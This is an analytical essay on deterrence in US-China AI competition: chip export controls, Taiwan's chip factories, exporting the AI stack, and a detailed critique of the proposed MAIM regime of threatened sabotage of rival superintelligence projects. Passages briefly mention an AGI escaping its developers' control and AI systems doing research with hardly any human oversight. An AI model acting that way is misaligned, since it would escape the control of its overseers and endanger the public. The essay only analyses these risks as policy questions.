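Lonergan draws a lesson from cyberspace, where great powers have struggled to deter malicious activity in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks. A threat that covered only the theft of model weights from a few leading companies would probably work better than one that covered every hostile act against American AI. It would still need a punishment that Washington had not already imposed, and Washington already restricts many of the goods Chinese AI companies most want to buy.

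### Withholding chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, and to the tools, software and skilled workers needed to make them. These controls limit what China can do, whatever its leaders intend, so in Snyder's terms they are closer to defence than to deterrence.

The West did something similar in the Cold War, when it denied advanced military technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg broke the rules by selling the Soviets milling machines, which led to quieter propellers and made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. CoCom's members had wanted those submarines to stay noisy, whatever Moscow promised about where it would send them.

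Withholding goods deters a rival only if it depends on the rival's conduct. Suppose an attack would be worth 20 to a state that kept its access to foreign chips, and losing that access would subtract 30. If the supplier will cut the state off only after an attack, attacking is worth 20 − 30 = −10 and peace is worth 0, so the state does not attack. If the supplier has already cut it off, attacking is still worth −10 but peace is now worth −30, so attacking is 20 better than peace. The embargo could still prevent the attack by weakening the army until its chance of success fell below 40 per cent, but it would then be limiting the state's capacity rather than deterring it.

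American officials knew they were giving up leverage. Soon after the controls appeared, CNAS's *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) described them as a bet that damaging China's capabilities now was worth more than keeping a threat for later. The bet may have been a good one, but officials who made it should not expect the controls to discourage an invasion of Taiwan, except by weakening the forces that would carry it out.

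In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, proposes preserving more leverage over China. He would keep chips out of Chinese missiles and supercomputers but otherwise let China keep buying them. He would withhold the equipment and parts China needs to make its own, including tools for older generations of chips. He compares this to letting China buy oil while stopping it from becoming OPEC. China would remain dependent on foreign chips, and its leaders would have to consider losing them if they attacked Taiwan.

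This approach fits deterrence theory better than a general embargo does, because it specifies which act would trigger punishment and holds the punishment in reserve until then. CNAS says two of its researchers, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie, also look to chipmaking equipment for lasting leverage, although they want to restrict chips as well.

Assurance is difficult because the United States has to hold back Chinese industry in peacetime to keep China dependent. Beijing therefore bears part of the penalty even if it leaves Taiwan alone. It is also trying to end this dependence. Pottinger reports official goals of meeting 70 per cent of China's demand for chips from domestic production by 2025 and 80 per cent by 2030, and two rounds of subsidies worth about $310 billion in total. He concedes that export controls usually delay a rival rather than stop it. If so, the threat of a cut-off is strongest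 at the start and weakens as Chinese factories improve.

Other proposals would let China earn back its access. Laurence Wilse-Samson's online textbook, *Foundations of Economic Statecraft*, distinguishes pressure meant to deter or compel from pressure meant to contain, and argues that even modest restrictions can succeed if they hit a real weakness and offer a way out. The 2022 controls hit a real weakness but offered no way out, which helps explain why Chinese policymakers see them as containment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let suppliers loosen restrictions if they could verify China's assurances. That would give Beijing a reason to comply, though it would have to trust a future Congress not to restore the restrictions even if China complied.

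The Trump administration partly relaxed the controls in January 2026. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that a new rule introduced case-by-case review of licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to eligible Chinese buyers, which officials had previously refused by default. Renewed sales could in theory give China something to lose, but the rule's conditions concern the sale and the buyer, not what the Chinese navy does near Taiwan.

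### Mutual dependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out a theory of chokepoints in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global trade and finance run through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it to spy on others or cut them off. The United States had done both with the international banking system. To do this, a state needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owners obey, as well as a favourable location. Washington claims such authority over many chips and chipmaking machines made abroad, on the grounds that their makers use American technology.

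Applying this to AI assumes that American dominance of a few specialised areas creates chokepoints Washington can use. A Wilson Center paper describes this assumption and two common objections to it, that Chinese firms will evade the controls or innovate past them. The companies that control these chokepoints may not help much either. Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* describes how, a month after Washington tightened the rules, Nvidia was preparing another line of compliant chips for customers in China.

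Another political scientist, Joseph Nye, described a gentler mechanism, entanglement, in work on deterrence in cyberspace. Two countries become so dependent on each other that an attack on one also hurts the other. If China crippled the American banking system, for instance, it would damage its own exports and the value of its dollar reserves. Entanglement mostly avoids the credibility problem because nobody has to decide to retaliate. It also needs less communication, as long as the attacker understands its own economy.

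Weaponizing a chokepoint tends to destroy entanglement, because each time a government cuts off a supply, or seems about to, the other side has a reason to find a substitute. A supplier can thus end the dependence that might have restrained its rival in a later, more serious crisis.

The trade fight of 2025 illustrates both ideas. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces how it unfolded. After Trump announced very high tariffs in April, China put several rare earths, metals used in magnets and weapons, on its export control list. In mid-May, after new American guidance on Huawei's AI chips, China stopped exporting rare earths altogether. Washington then restricted exports of chip-design software and ethane, which is used to make plastics. In June the two sides agreed to back down. In September Washington extended its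 controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and two weeks later China announced much broader rules on rare earths. The two governments then agreed to suspend those measures for a year.

These controls worked better as coercion than the 2022 chip controls had, because each government had a fairly good idea of what would make the pressure stop. But they compelled the other side to stop without having deterred it from starting. China's hold on rare earths was well known in April 2025, and it did not prevent the tariffs.

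CSIS is more critical, arguing that when Washington trades away controls it had called essential to national security, allies begin to doubt the reasons for them and become less willing to join in. Even brief restrictions have lasting effects. After the United States cut off China's access to design software, Beijing moved money to Chinese alternatives, and its sense of urgency remained after Washington reversed the decision a few weeks later. This is a problem for deterrence theory, because the target has no reason to comply with a control that can never end, but if Washington lifts one as part of a trade deal, the next will look like something it is willing to bargain away.

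China has its own version of deterrence through dependence. In a 2020 speech that Pottinger quotes, Xi called for tightening the world's reliance on Chinese production to create "a powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability" against foreigners who might cut off supplies. Here, at least, it is clear whom China wants to deter and from what. Beijing has also restricted trade with Australia, Norway, South Korea and others to compel them to change their policies. In January 2026 it imposed export controls on Japan. According to CSIS, shipments of the controlled products fell by 43 per cent in the first two months, and those of rare earths by 78 per cent. China can also retaliate well beyond minerals. RUSI's *Limits of Economic Deterrence in the US-China Tech Competition* lists antitrust investigations of American technology companies and tariffs of 10 to 15 per cent on goods such as coal,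 crude oil and farm products.

Chokepoints can be hard to use precisely. War on the Rocks, an online strategy journal, describes China's rare-earth leverage as imprecise because it comes from the scale of Chinese refining. In August 2025 a disrupted shipment raised China's own benchmark price for one important material by about 40 per cent. The journal also notes that the Pentagon holds several months of rare-earth supplies for some defence manufacturers, and that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's worth. A carmaker with a year's supply of magnets can wait out a three-month embargo. CSIS's *Deny, Deflect, Deter* (2023) applies denial to economic coercion in this way, recommending measures that would make Chinese pressure less likely to succeed. Stockpiling doesn't require a lead in AI or threaten other countries.

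### Taiwan's chip factories

People in Taiwan often call the island's chip industry a "silicon shield". The phrase can mean that China holds back because a war would wreck the factories and hurt its own economy, which Nye calls entanglement. It can also mean that the United States and others would defend Taiwan because the factories matter so much to the rest of the world. This is ordinary extended deterrence, and it depends on what China thinks the United States would do.

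Pottinger is unconvinced that a shield exists, and writes that if it does, "Beijing does not yet fear it". Some Chinese nationalists see the factories as a reason to invade, because China could nationalise them. Pottinger thinks they are mistaken, because a captured factory would still need Taiwanese engineers and a daily supply of parts, software and materials from American, Japanese and other foreign companies. Chip designers would also stop trusting it with their designs. But an invader who wrongly expected to capture a working industry could attack anyway.

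Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested in 2021 that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. Destroying them would keep them out of China's hands, but it would also ruin Taiwan's economy when Taiwan most needed foreign help. Beijing might well doubt that Taiwan would go through with it.

American chip controls can weaken the shield, because TSMC makes many of the chips that China cannot buy. Suppose China would lose chips worth 25 in a war. The value of the attack in the running example then falls from 20 to −5, and China does not attack. If controls have already cut off half of those chips, China would lose only the other 12.5, and attacking would be worth 7.5 more than peace. The effect could be even stronger in an AI race. American companies train their models on chips made in Taiwan, so destroying the factories might set the United States back further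 than China. A Chinese government could regard that as a gain if it believed AI would decide national power, and the stronger that belief, the less the factories would protect Taiwan.

TSMC is building factories in Arizona and elsewhere, and Pottinger wants it to spread production further. One fear is that China would act against Taiwan before the move was complete. Beijing would have reason to do so if it wants to seize the factories or deny their output to the Americans, since it would gain less from either as production leaves. But if Beijing is holding back because it needs Taiwanese chips, or because it expects the Americans to fight for them, it would do better to wait while its own factories improve and American interest in the island shrinks. Moving production could therefore hasten a war or postpone one, depending on which motive is stronger.

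Perhaps neither motive matters much. Pottinger himself thinks semiconductors are unlikely to be a primary factor in a decision to invade. He seems right, since Beijing claimed Taiwan for almost four decades before TSMC existed and would presumably keep claiming it if the company moved to Arizona. He argues more modestly that Xi would invade out of optimism, and that dependence on foreign chips might make him less optimistic.

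### Exporting the stack

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, and in July its AI Action Plan called for exporting the "full stack" of chips, models and applications to allies. The reasoning is that a country whose ministries and hospitals run on American technology will find it expensive to switch to China's.

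This is the vaguest of the four ideas as a form of deterrence. Its immediate aim is to discourage partners from buying Chinese systems, and its effect on Beijing is indirect. A larger American technology bloc could enforce a wider embargo after an attack on Taiwan, and an American company's data centre might give Washington a reason to defend the country that hosted it. Either could make Beijing more cautious, but only if Beijing expected the partners to support Washington in a crisis.

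Partners may hedge instead, because the costs that make it hard for them to leave also let Washington pressure them. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* calls a global ecosystem built on American AI essential to the strategy, and criticizes the United States for pushing its allies away from it. Some countries are trying to replace American companies with local ones, even where the local products are not ready. CSIS expects the same of foreign manufacturers, who have reason to design out American parts if they think Washington might cut them off arbitrarily. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent limits on their supply.

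Chinese companies make hedging easier by publishing the weights of models such as Kimi K3. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS observes that these models are becoming popular abroad as free alternatives that users can adapt. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that controls on chips may slow the training of later models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from releasing one it has already trained. Once a ministry in Jakarta has downloaded the weights, neither Beijing nor Washington can take them back. China therefore has less leverage than it would through a subscription service, which gives a cautious government a good reason to choose the Chinese model. That government can run the model on American chips, so it need not commit to either country's whole stack.

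The United States also depends on its partners. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis of AI's economic winners (CFR) notes that countries without a broad lead in AI can keep leverage if they dominate one essential input. The Netherlands, home of ASML, is an obvious example. American officials need such partners to enforce their controls and have to offer them something in return. A believable promise never to cut them off would be the most useful offer they could make, but the power to cut countries off is much of the stack's strategic appeal.

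### How a lead would become power

All these ideas assume that a lead in AI gives a country something it can use. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes examines that assumption by supposing that AGI is imminent or already exists and asking how it might change the balance between the United States and China. He proposes five mechanisms: faster growth and greater productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects.

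None of them is automatic, because Stokes argues that AGI would have to perform specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that sometimes it would not. For example, even an excellent destroyer design adds no ships to the fleet until a shipyard has enough welders to build them.

The economic mechanism depends on how long the lead lasts. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. Suppose two economies of equal size both grow by 5 per cent a year until AI raises one country's growth to 10 per cent. If the other country matches that rate after a year, the leader ends up about 5 per cent richer. If it takes ten years, the leader ends up almost 60 per cent richer, which could pay for a much larger navy. A lead of a few months in the best models looks more like the first case, unless the models help to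 widen the gap.

New weapons would face limits too. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that cyberattacks have done real damage but have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. It adds that even an AGI would have no reliable way into computers that aren't connected to a network. Isolating computers would slow an attacker down but wouldn't always keep one out. The Stuxnet worm got into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably on USB drives.

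On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that as long as nuclear deterrence survives, even a country far ahead in AI has limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival. If AI undermined that deterrence, for example by making submarines easy to find, the leading country might be able to coerce almost anyone. How much power a lead in AI would give therefore depends largely on technical questions about sensors and missiles, which nobody outside government can answer with much confidence.

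The remaining mechanisms can work against the country that is ahead. An AGI that escaped its developers' control would probably harm their own country first. Mass unemployment could divide a country even if it led on every technical measure. Influence over information is limited because a government that distrusts foreign models can block them, as China already does.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written by four OpenAI employees, examines similar questions through interviews with security experts. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells AI to governments and needs enormous amounts of computing power. The paper suggests tracking "National Inference Compute", the rate at which a country can run AI models at a given quality. A government that adopted this as a measure of national strength would have good reason to buy more of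 what OpenAI sells. The 18 people thanked for interviews include OpenAI's chief economist, and none worked for a Chinese institution. The interviews are therefore evidence of what American insiders think, but not much evidence of what would deter Beijing.

The paper is less one-sided than its origin might suggest. Its interviewees often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues also warn that a country could weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI. None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict what would happen.

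Their most useful question is whether ten times as much computing power would give a country a decisive advantage in scientific discovery. They cite an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, in which productivity worldwide doubles in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the biggest so far. Training runs have historically grown fourfold to fivefold a year, and at that pace they would take about five years to reach that size. If AGI needs a much larger run, that doubling comes later or not at all.

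A small advantage in planning could also suddenly decide a campaign. Suppose one country's AI can plan 12 moves ahead and its rival's only 8. Only the rival would fall into a trap that becomes visible at the tenth move. This holds only if war is enough like a board game for planning depth to matter this much, which nobody has established.

The paper then considers two countries, one permanently behind the other in AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker country has little reason to attack, because it can live with being behind. If they arrive abruptly and are decisive, it may prefer a war now to whatever the leader could do to it later. This is a problem for the claim that a lead deters, because a gradual lead is safer to hold but deters less, while a decisive lead might deter nearly everything once it existed, but the risk of war would be greatest just before then. Stokes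 adds that AGI might not arrive as a single visible event, in which case the weaker country would have to guess how much time it had left.

Stokes does not seem to expect a lead to be impossible to overcome, since he advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Chinese officials could use the same reasoning to justify theft. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that Washington call theft intolerable, but that would be hard to do while planning its own.

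Rivals of a country close to a decisive lead would most want assurance that it would not use that lead against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how foreign governments might see a United States that had acquired powerful AI well before anyone else. They might fear "trampling", the paper's term for the United States using its advantage to threaten their survival. An American president could sincerely promise not to do this, but the promise would have to bind later presidents too, at a time when no other country could punish them for breaking it. A government that did not trust the promise would have a reason to stop the American project before it succeeded.

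## The proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would threaten to disable any rival's project to dominate the world with superintelligence before it succeeded. The three men use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, whereas the US government now uses it for AI in general. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt had chaired the national commission on AI, and Wang was at the time running Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models.

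MAIM is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim about pre-eminence. The White House hopes a large American lead will deter other countries, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that a large enough lead would provoke them. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that accepting MAIM would lock in the present balance of power, and that Washington may not want to give up its chance of dominance.

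### Why a rival would want to attack

The argument starts from the claim that a country that builds a superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of it, and still endangers its rivals if it doesn't. With the superintelligence under its control, the country could invent weapons faster than its rivals could find answers, and might even make their nuclear forces useless. Better safety research therefore reassures rivals only about loss of control, and they might be more worried if they learned that the country could control its superintelligence perfectly.

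Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises would not help. For example, an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

They expect the danger to peak during an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human oversight. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. At that speed, a lead that hardly mattered before could become decisive. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If the United States began doing a decade's worth of research a year, a six-month head start would give it five years' worth of progress before China began its own recursion. At a decade's worth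 a month, it would gain sixty years' worth.

The other premise is that large AI projects are easy to damage. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too big and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax and the supply chains for the best chips as fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on getting ahead.

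A government that expects to be dominated has both a motive and the means to sabotage its rival's AI project. If every great power understands this, none will make an open bid for dominance, because each would expect to lose its own project.

Critics doubt the first premise. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that capabilities may advance without a sudden jump, that China could steal whatever the Americans built, and that a nuclear power could protect enough of its weapons to hit back. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that being one step ahead may not be enough. If AI progress comes in thirty steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. MAIM could still work if these critics are right, because it depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence rather than what it would actually do. But leaders on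 both sides must believe the premise and know that the other side believes it too.

### Keeping the projects vulnerable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder that starts with covert interference, moves up to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities, and ends with broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

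The proposal includes several measures meant to keep deterrence stable. States would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They would discuss which projects they considered intolerable. They would also accept inspections, perhaps aided by AI, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from a data centre running chatbots. A government will more readily attack an isolated building than one in a suburb, so remote siting makes the threat of sabotage more believable, but it also makes an attack based on a mistake more likely.

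The strangest requirement is that states should not protect their AI projects too well, because a rival might see heavy fortification as preparation for a bid. The 1972 treaty on missile defences is a precedent, since under it the Americans and Soviets each agreed to stay open to nuclear attack. But weak security lets a rival steal a model as well as sabotage it. A defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's article, welcomed this up to a point because theft also narrows the gap between the two countries, though American companies are unlikely to agree.

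Wildeford and Delaney complain that the proposal blurs a forecast with a recommendation. The forecast is that states will sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone approves, and the recommendation is that they should keep their own projects vulnerable and organise the threats of sabotage. The forecast could be right even if the recommendation is bad.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

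The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. That was deterrence by punishment, because neither side could stop the first missiles but whoever fired them could expect ruin in return. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, since the threat of sabotage is supposed to convince a rival that its project will fail. The attack would also come before the rival had done any harm.

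Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison does little to support MAIM as a deterrent, because deterrence had already failed by the time the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. "Pre-emption" is also too favourable a term. Strategists usually keep it for striking an enemy who is about to strike, and sabotaging a research project because of what its owner might do with the results is closer to preventive attack.

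Michael Mazarr, who led the study of 39 deterrence cases for the US Army, thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes part of the system.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the nuclear parallel was only a teaching aid, so pointing out features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks is a weak objection. That seems fair, because a different kind of deterrence might not need all seven of the features Wildeford and Delaney list, which include unmistakable warning and near-certain retaliation. But if the parallel is only a teaching aid, the long nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would work.

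*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early critique by Mazarr and two RAND colleagues (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), raises a more basic difficulty with denial. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers sabotage, so it may as well go ahead with the programme.

Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage leaves it a 30 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is still 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. To deter the project by denial alone, the saboteur must push that chance below 10 per cent. If success is worth 1,000, a low estimate for world domination, the chance must fall below 1 per cent. The saboteur could instead threaten wider attacks that would do another 30 in damage, turning the expected gain of 20 in the first example into a loss of 10. This would be deterrence by punishment,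 which raises the usual doubts about whether the saboteur would carry out the threat and brings a much greater risk of war.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis describes this shift from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, published the paper. Abecassis accepts that cautious leaders might still hold back if they thought failure was likely enough, even when the average outcome favoured going ahead. But he also expects fear of losing to make some leaders more reckless.

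Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. The racer would have to divert money from research to protection, and if it ignored each warning, other governments would have good evidence of its intentions. This answers the charge that MAIM would be useless, but it concedes a good deal, because slowing an undeterred rival is defence in Snyder's sense, not deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja also say they do not believe a state would race whatever the consequences if it expected such a response. They may be right, but they do not explain how the response would outweigh a prize as large as the one they describe.

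### The red line

Three of Abecassis's seven conditions for deterrence concern the red line, the act that would trigger a response. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, the other side must be able to see it cross, and both must understand where the line is.

Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. It also allows "salami slicing", in which a state approaches the forbidden act in steps too small to justify an attack. An earlier line does not solve the problem, because AI tends to improve in many areas at once, and a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too. Even developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after its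 main training ends.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

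The second answer is partly right. Laws against "unreasonable" behaviour restrain people without defining every case, and Schelling thought some uncertainty could make a threat more effective. But the grid is a poor comparison, because everyone would notice if it went down, and governments would then argue about who did it and how to respond. With automated research, the two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened.

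Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But the threat is convincing only if the state can tell whether its rival has crossed the line, and it needs inspections to tell. Ordinary spying could provide that information if it were good enough, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with spying and add verification later. Otherwise, the state would have to threaten something else, such as targets unconnected with dangerous AI, to get inspectors in. Abecassis calls this blackmail and expects states to resist it.

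He would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because factories and large buildings are easier to watch than research. This would mean governments stopping all advanced AI, including the useful kinds, which is a much bigger demand than MAIM's. That suits an institute that wants a halt, but a government that regards AI as the source of its future wealth would be hard to persuade.

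### Seeing the line in time

Jason Ross Arnold criticises MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks himself edits. Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips, computing power and data centres to track rivals' progress, when a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data might matter as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than comparable American ones.

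Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence when it was preparing a national cloud computing service, or that they might miss a new design that put China decisively ahead. Each government would have to watch many laboratories while the other tried to mislead it, and spying good enough to monitor a project would also be good enough to steal from it.

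False alarms are a problem even for good analysts, because genuine bids would be rare. Suppose a country has 200 large AI projects and 10 of them are bids for superintelligence. Its rival's analysts correctly flag 9 of the 10, but also wrongly flag one in ten of the other 190, or 19 projects. About two-thirds of their 28 alarms are false.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame AI races in general, not MAIM. They add that MAIM's inspections would improve matters. Spies would misread rival laboratories with or without MAIM, but a mistaken report does more damage when the government that receives it has already promised to act on such reports. Inspections would help if states agreed to them, but Arnold objects that some of the tools for inspecting scattered projects do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

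AI research has become more automated since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote, though people still direct it. This makes their red line easier to watch in some ways. Automated research is no longer a speculative idea that intelligence agencies have to explain to sceptical ministers. A company that publishes figures on how much of its research AI does roughly shows foreign governments how close it is to that line.

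Outsiders would struggle to tell when a project had crossed the line from AI-assisted to fully automated research, because most of the acceleration comes at the very end. Suppose AI does its share of the research almost instantly, so that the human share sets the pace. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90 per cent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent. Real gains would be smaller, because experiments take time and computing power whoever designs them. Still, the arithmetic supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that full automation differs greatly from assistance. From outside, the move from 90 to 99 per cent might be visible only as a small reduction in staff.

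The company could run its automated researchers on unreleased models, in the same data centres that serve its customers. It could keep a few employees to approve whatever the AI systems proposed, and claim that the research was not fully automated. Progress also shortens the warning time. If analysts need three months to be sure of what they are seeing, their government would have time to respond to a recursion that takes a year, but not to one that takes two months. Progress in 2026 has probably made fully automated research easier to see coming but harder to use as a trigger for sabotage. Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel, which either government could use to ask about a suspicious project, but the government asking would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

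### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state, which could rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it somewhere hard to reach. Abecassis adds that developers who discover interference can resume training from an earlier saved version of the model. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

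Mazarr goes further and says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This seems to conflict with Hendrycks and Khoja's picture of a few huge, exposed data centres, perhaps because the two sides have different tasks in mind. Delaying one very large training run might require damaging only a few sites, while keeping a great power out of advanced AI for years would require repeatedly damaging many more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that chips and algorithms would keep improving, so a state would eventually not need huge data centres to surpass today's best models. They conclude that MAIM could delay progress but probably not halt it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope it will hold for "some years", until states can agree on something more stable.

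The would-be saboteur also has to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Most people also now see training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but the threat will not be credible until attitudes change.

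MAIM's proponents have the stronger argument on attribution, meaning working out who carried out an attack. Wildeford and Delaney say that attacks by AI systems could be impossible to trace, which would leave the victim unsure whom to punish. But MAIM does not involve punishing anyone for an AI attack. A state that expects its project to be sabotaged has less reason to start it, whoever the saboteur might be.

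But this reply conflicts with another part of the plan, because sabotage meant as a warning has to be traceable. The lower rungs of the ladder are supposed to show a rival that it is going too far. A rival that mistakes covert sabotage for a technical fault gets no warning, and one that blames the wrong country starts a quarrel with that country instead.

### Attacking too early

Rehman and colleagues were most worried about a premature or mistaken attack. Nobody would know exactly when a rival's AI was about to become decisive, so each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state would also have a reason to hurry, because it might hope to finish its superintelligence before anyone attacked and then use it to prevent the attack.

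Hendrycks and Khoja again answer that these dangers come from the race. If states are rational and do not cooperate, they say, escalation is unavoidable, and MAIM at least replaces unstructured pre-emption with warnings and agreed procedures. This is a good reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a world in which no one fears superintelligence, but it does not show that MAIM is better than other ways of handling that fear. MAIM's red lines and talks might make a mistaken attack less likely, though states could adopt both without threatening sabotage.

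The threat itself could make things worse by giving states a reason to hide their work, which would make that work harder for rivals to judge. Hendrycks and Khoja count the cost of protecting a project as a benefit of MAIM, because it takes money from research, but they also treat protection as a sign of hostile intentions. So if a company tightened its security against ordinary criminals, its country could appear to be preparing a bid for dominance.

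MAIM has one advantage over a policy of keeping the largest possible lead. It targets a particular activity, so in principle a state that avoids fully automated research can expect its rivals to leave it alone. This gives states some assurance, but it is less convincing because Hendrycks and Khoja also want the red lines to evolve over time.

### When preventive attack becomes tempting

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would lead a state to use force over AGI. The abstract of the RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, describes the probability of war as low in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash reached this judgement by working through three scenarios, since there are no past cases to count.

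They argue that the temptation to attack depends on the kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what its downsides would be, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. It is strongest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country to build AGI to keep its advantage.

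Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), that officials who come to understand how powerful AI could be are also more likely to consider attacking. He describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. Most of them would immediately say that officials should be told, but he notes that this answer does not settle the matter. The problem is particularly serious for MAIM, which cannot deter leaders unless they believe that superintelligence would be decisive. Persuading them of that would strengthen both the deterrent and the temptation to attack.

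Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a country that already has AGI may expect to win with few losses, while a country that is behind has to attack a stronger opponent. MAIM mainly concerns the second case, in which the laggard threatens the leader. If the first case is more dangerous, American planners should worry about a future US government attacking to protect its own monopoly, as well as about an attack by Beijing.

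In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney explains the temptation with a theory from the political scientist James Fearon. War is wasteful, so two rational governments should usually prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength. They may fail to reach one because each hides or exaggerates its strength, or because a country about to become much stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep the deal later. Delaney considers this commitment problem the bigger danger in the run-up to superintelligence. Better inspections would help reveal each side's strength but do little about the commitment problem, because a government that had been entirely open about its AI could still break its promises once it was strong enough.

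If AGI depends on enormous amounts of computing power, Burdette and Demelash want data centres to be dispersed, hardened and redundant, so that an attacker cannot stop the project by hitting a few sites. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, under which states would leave their projects exposed.

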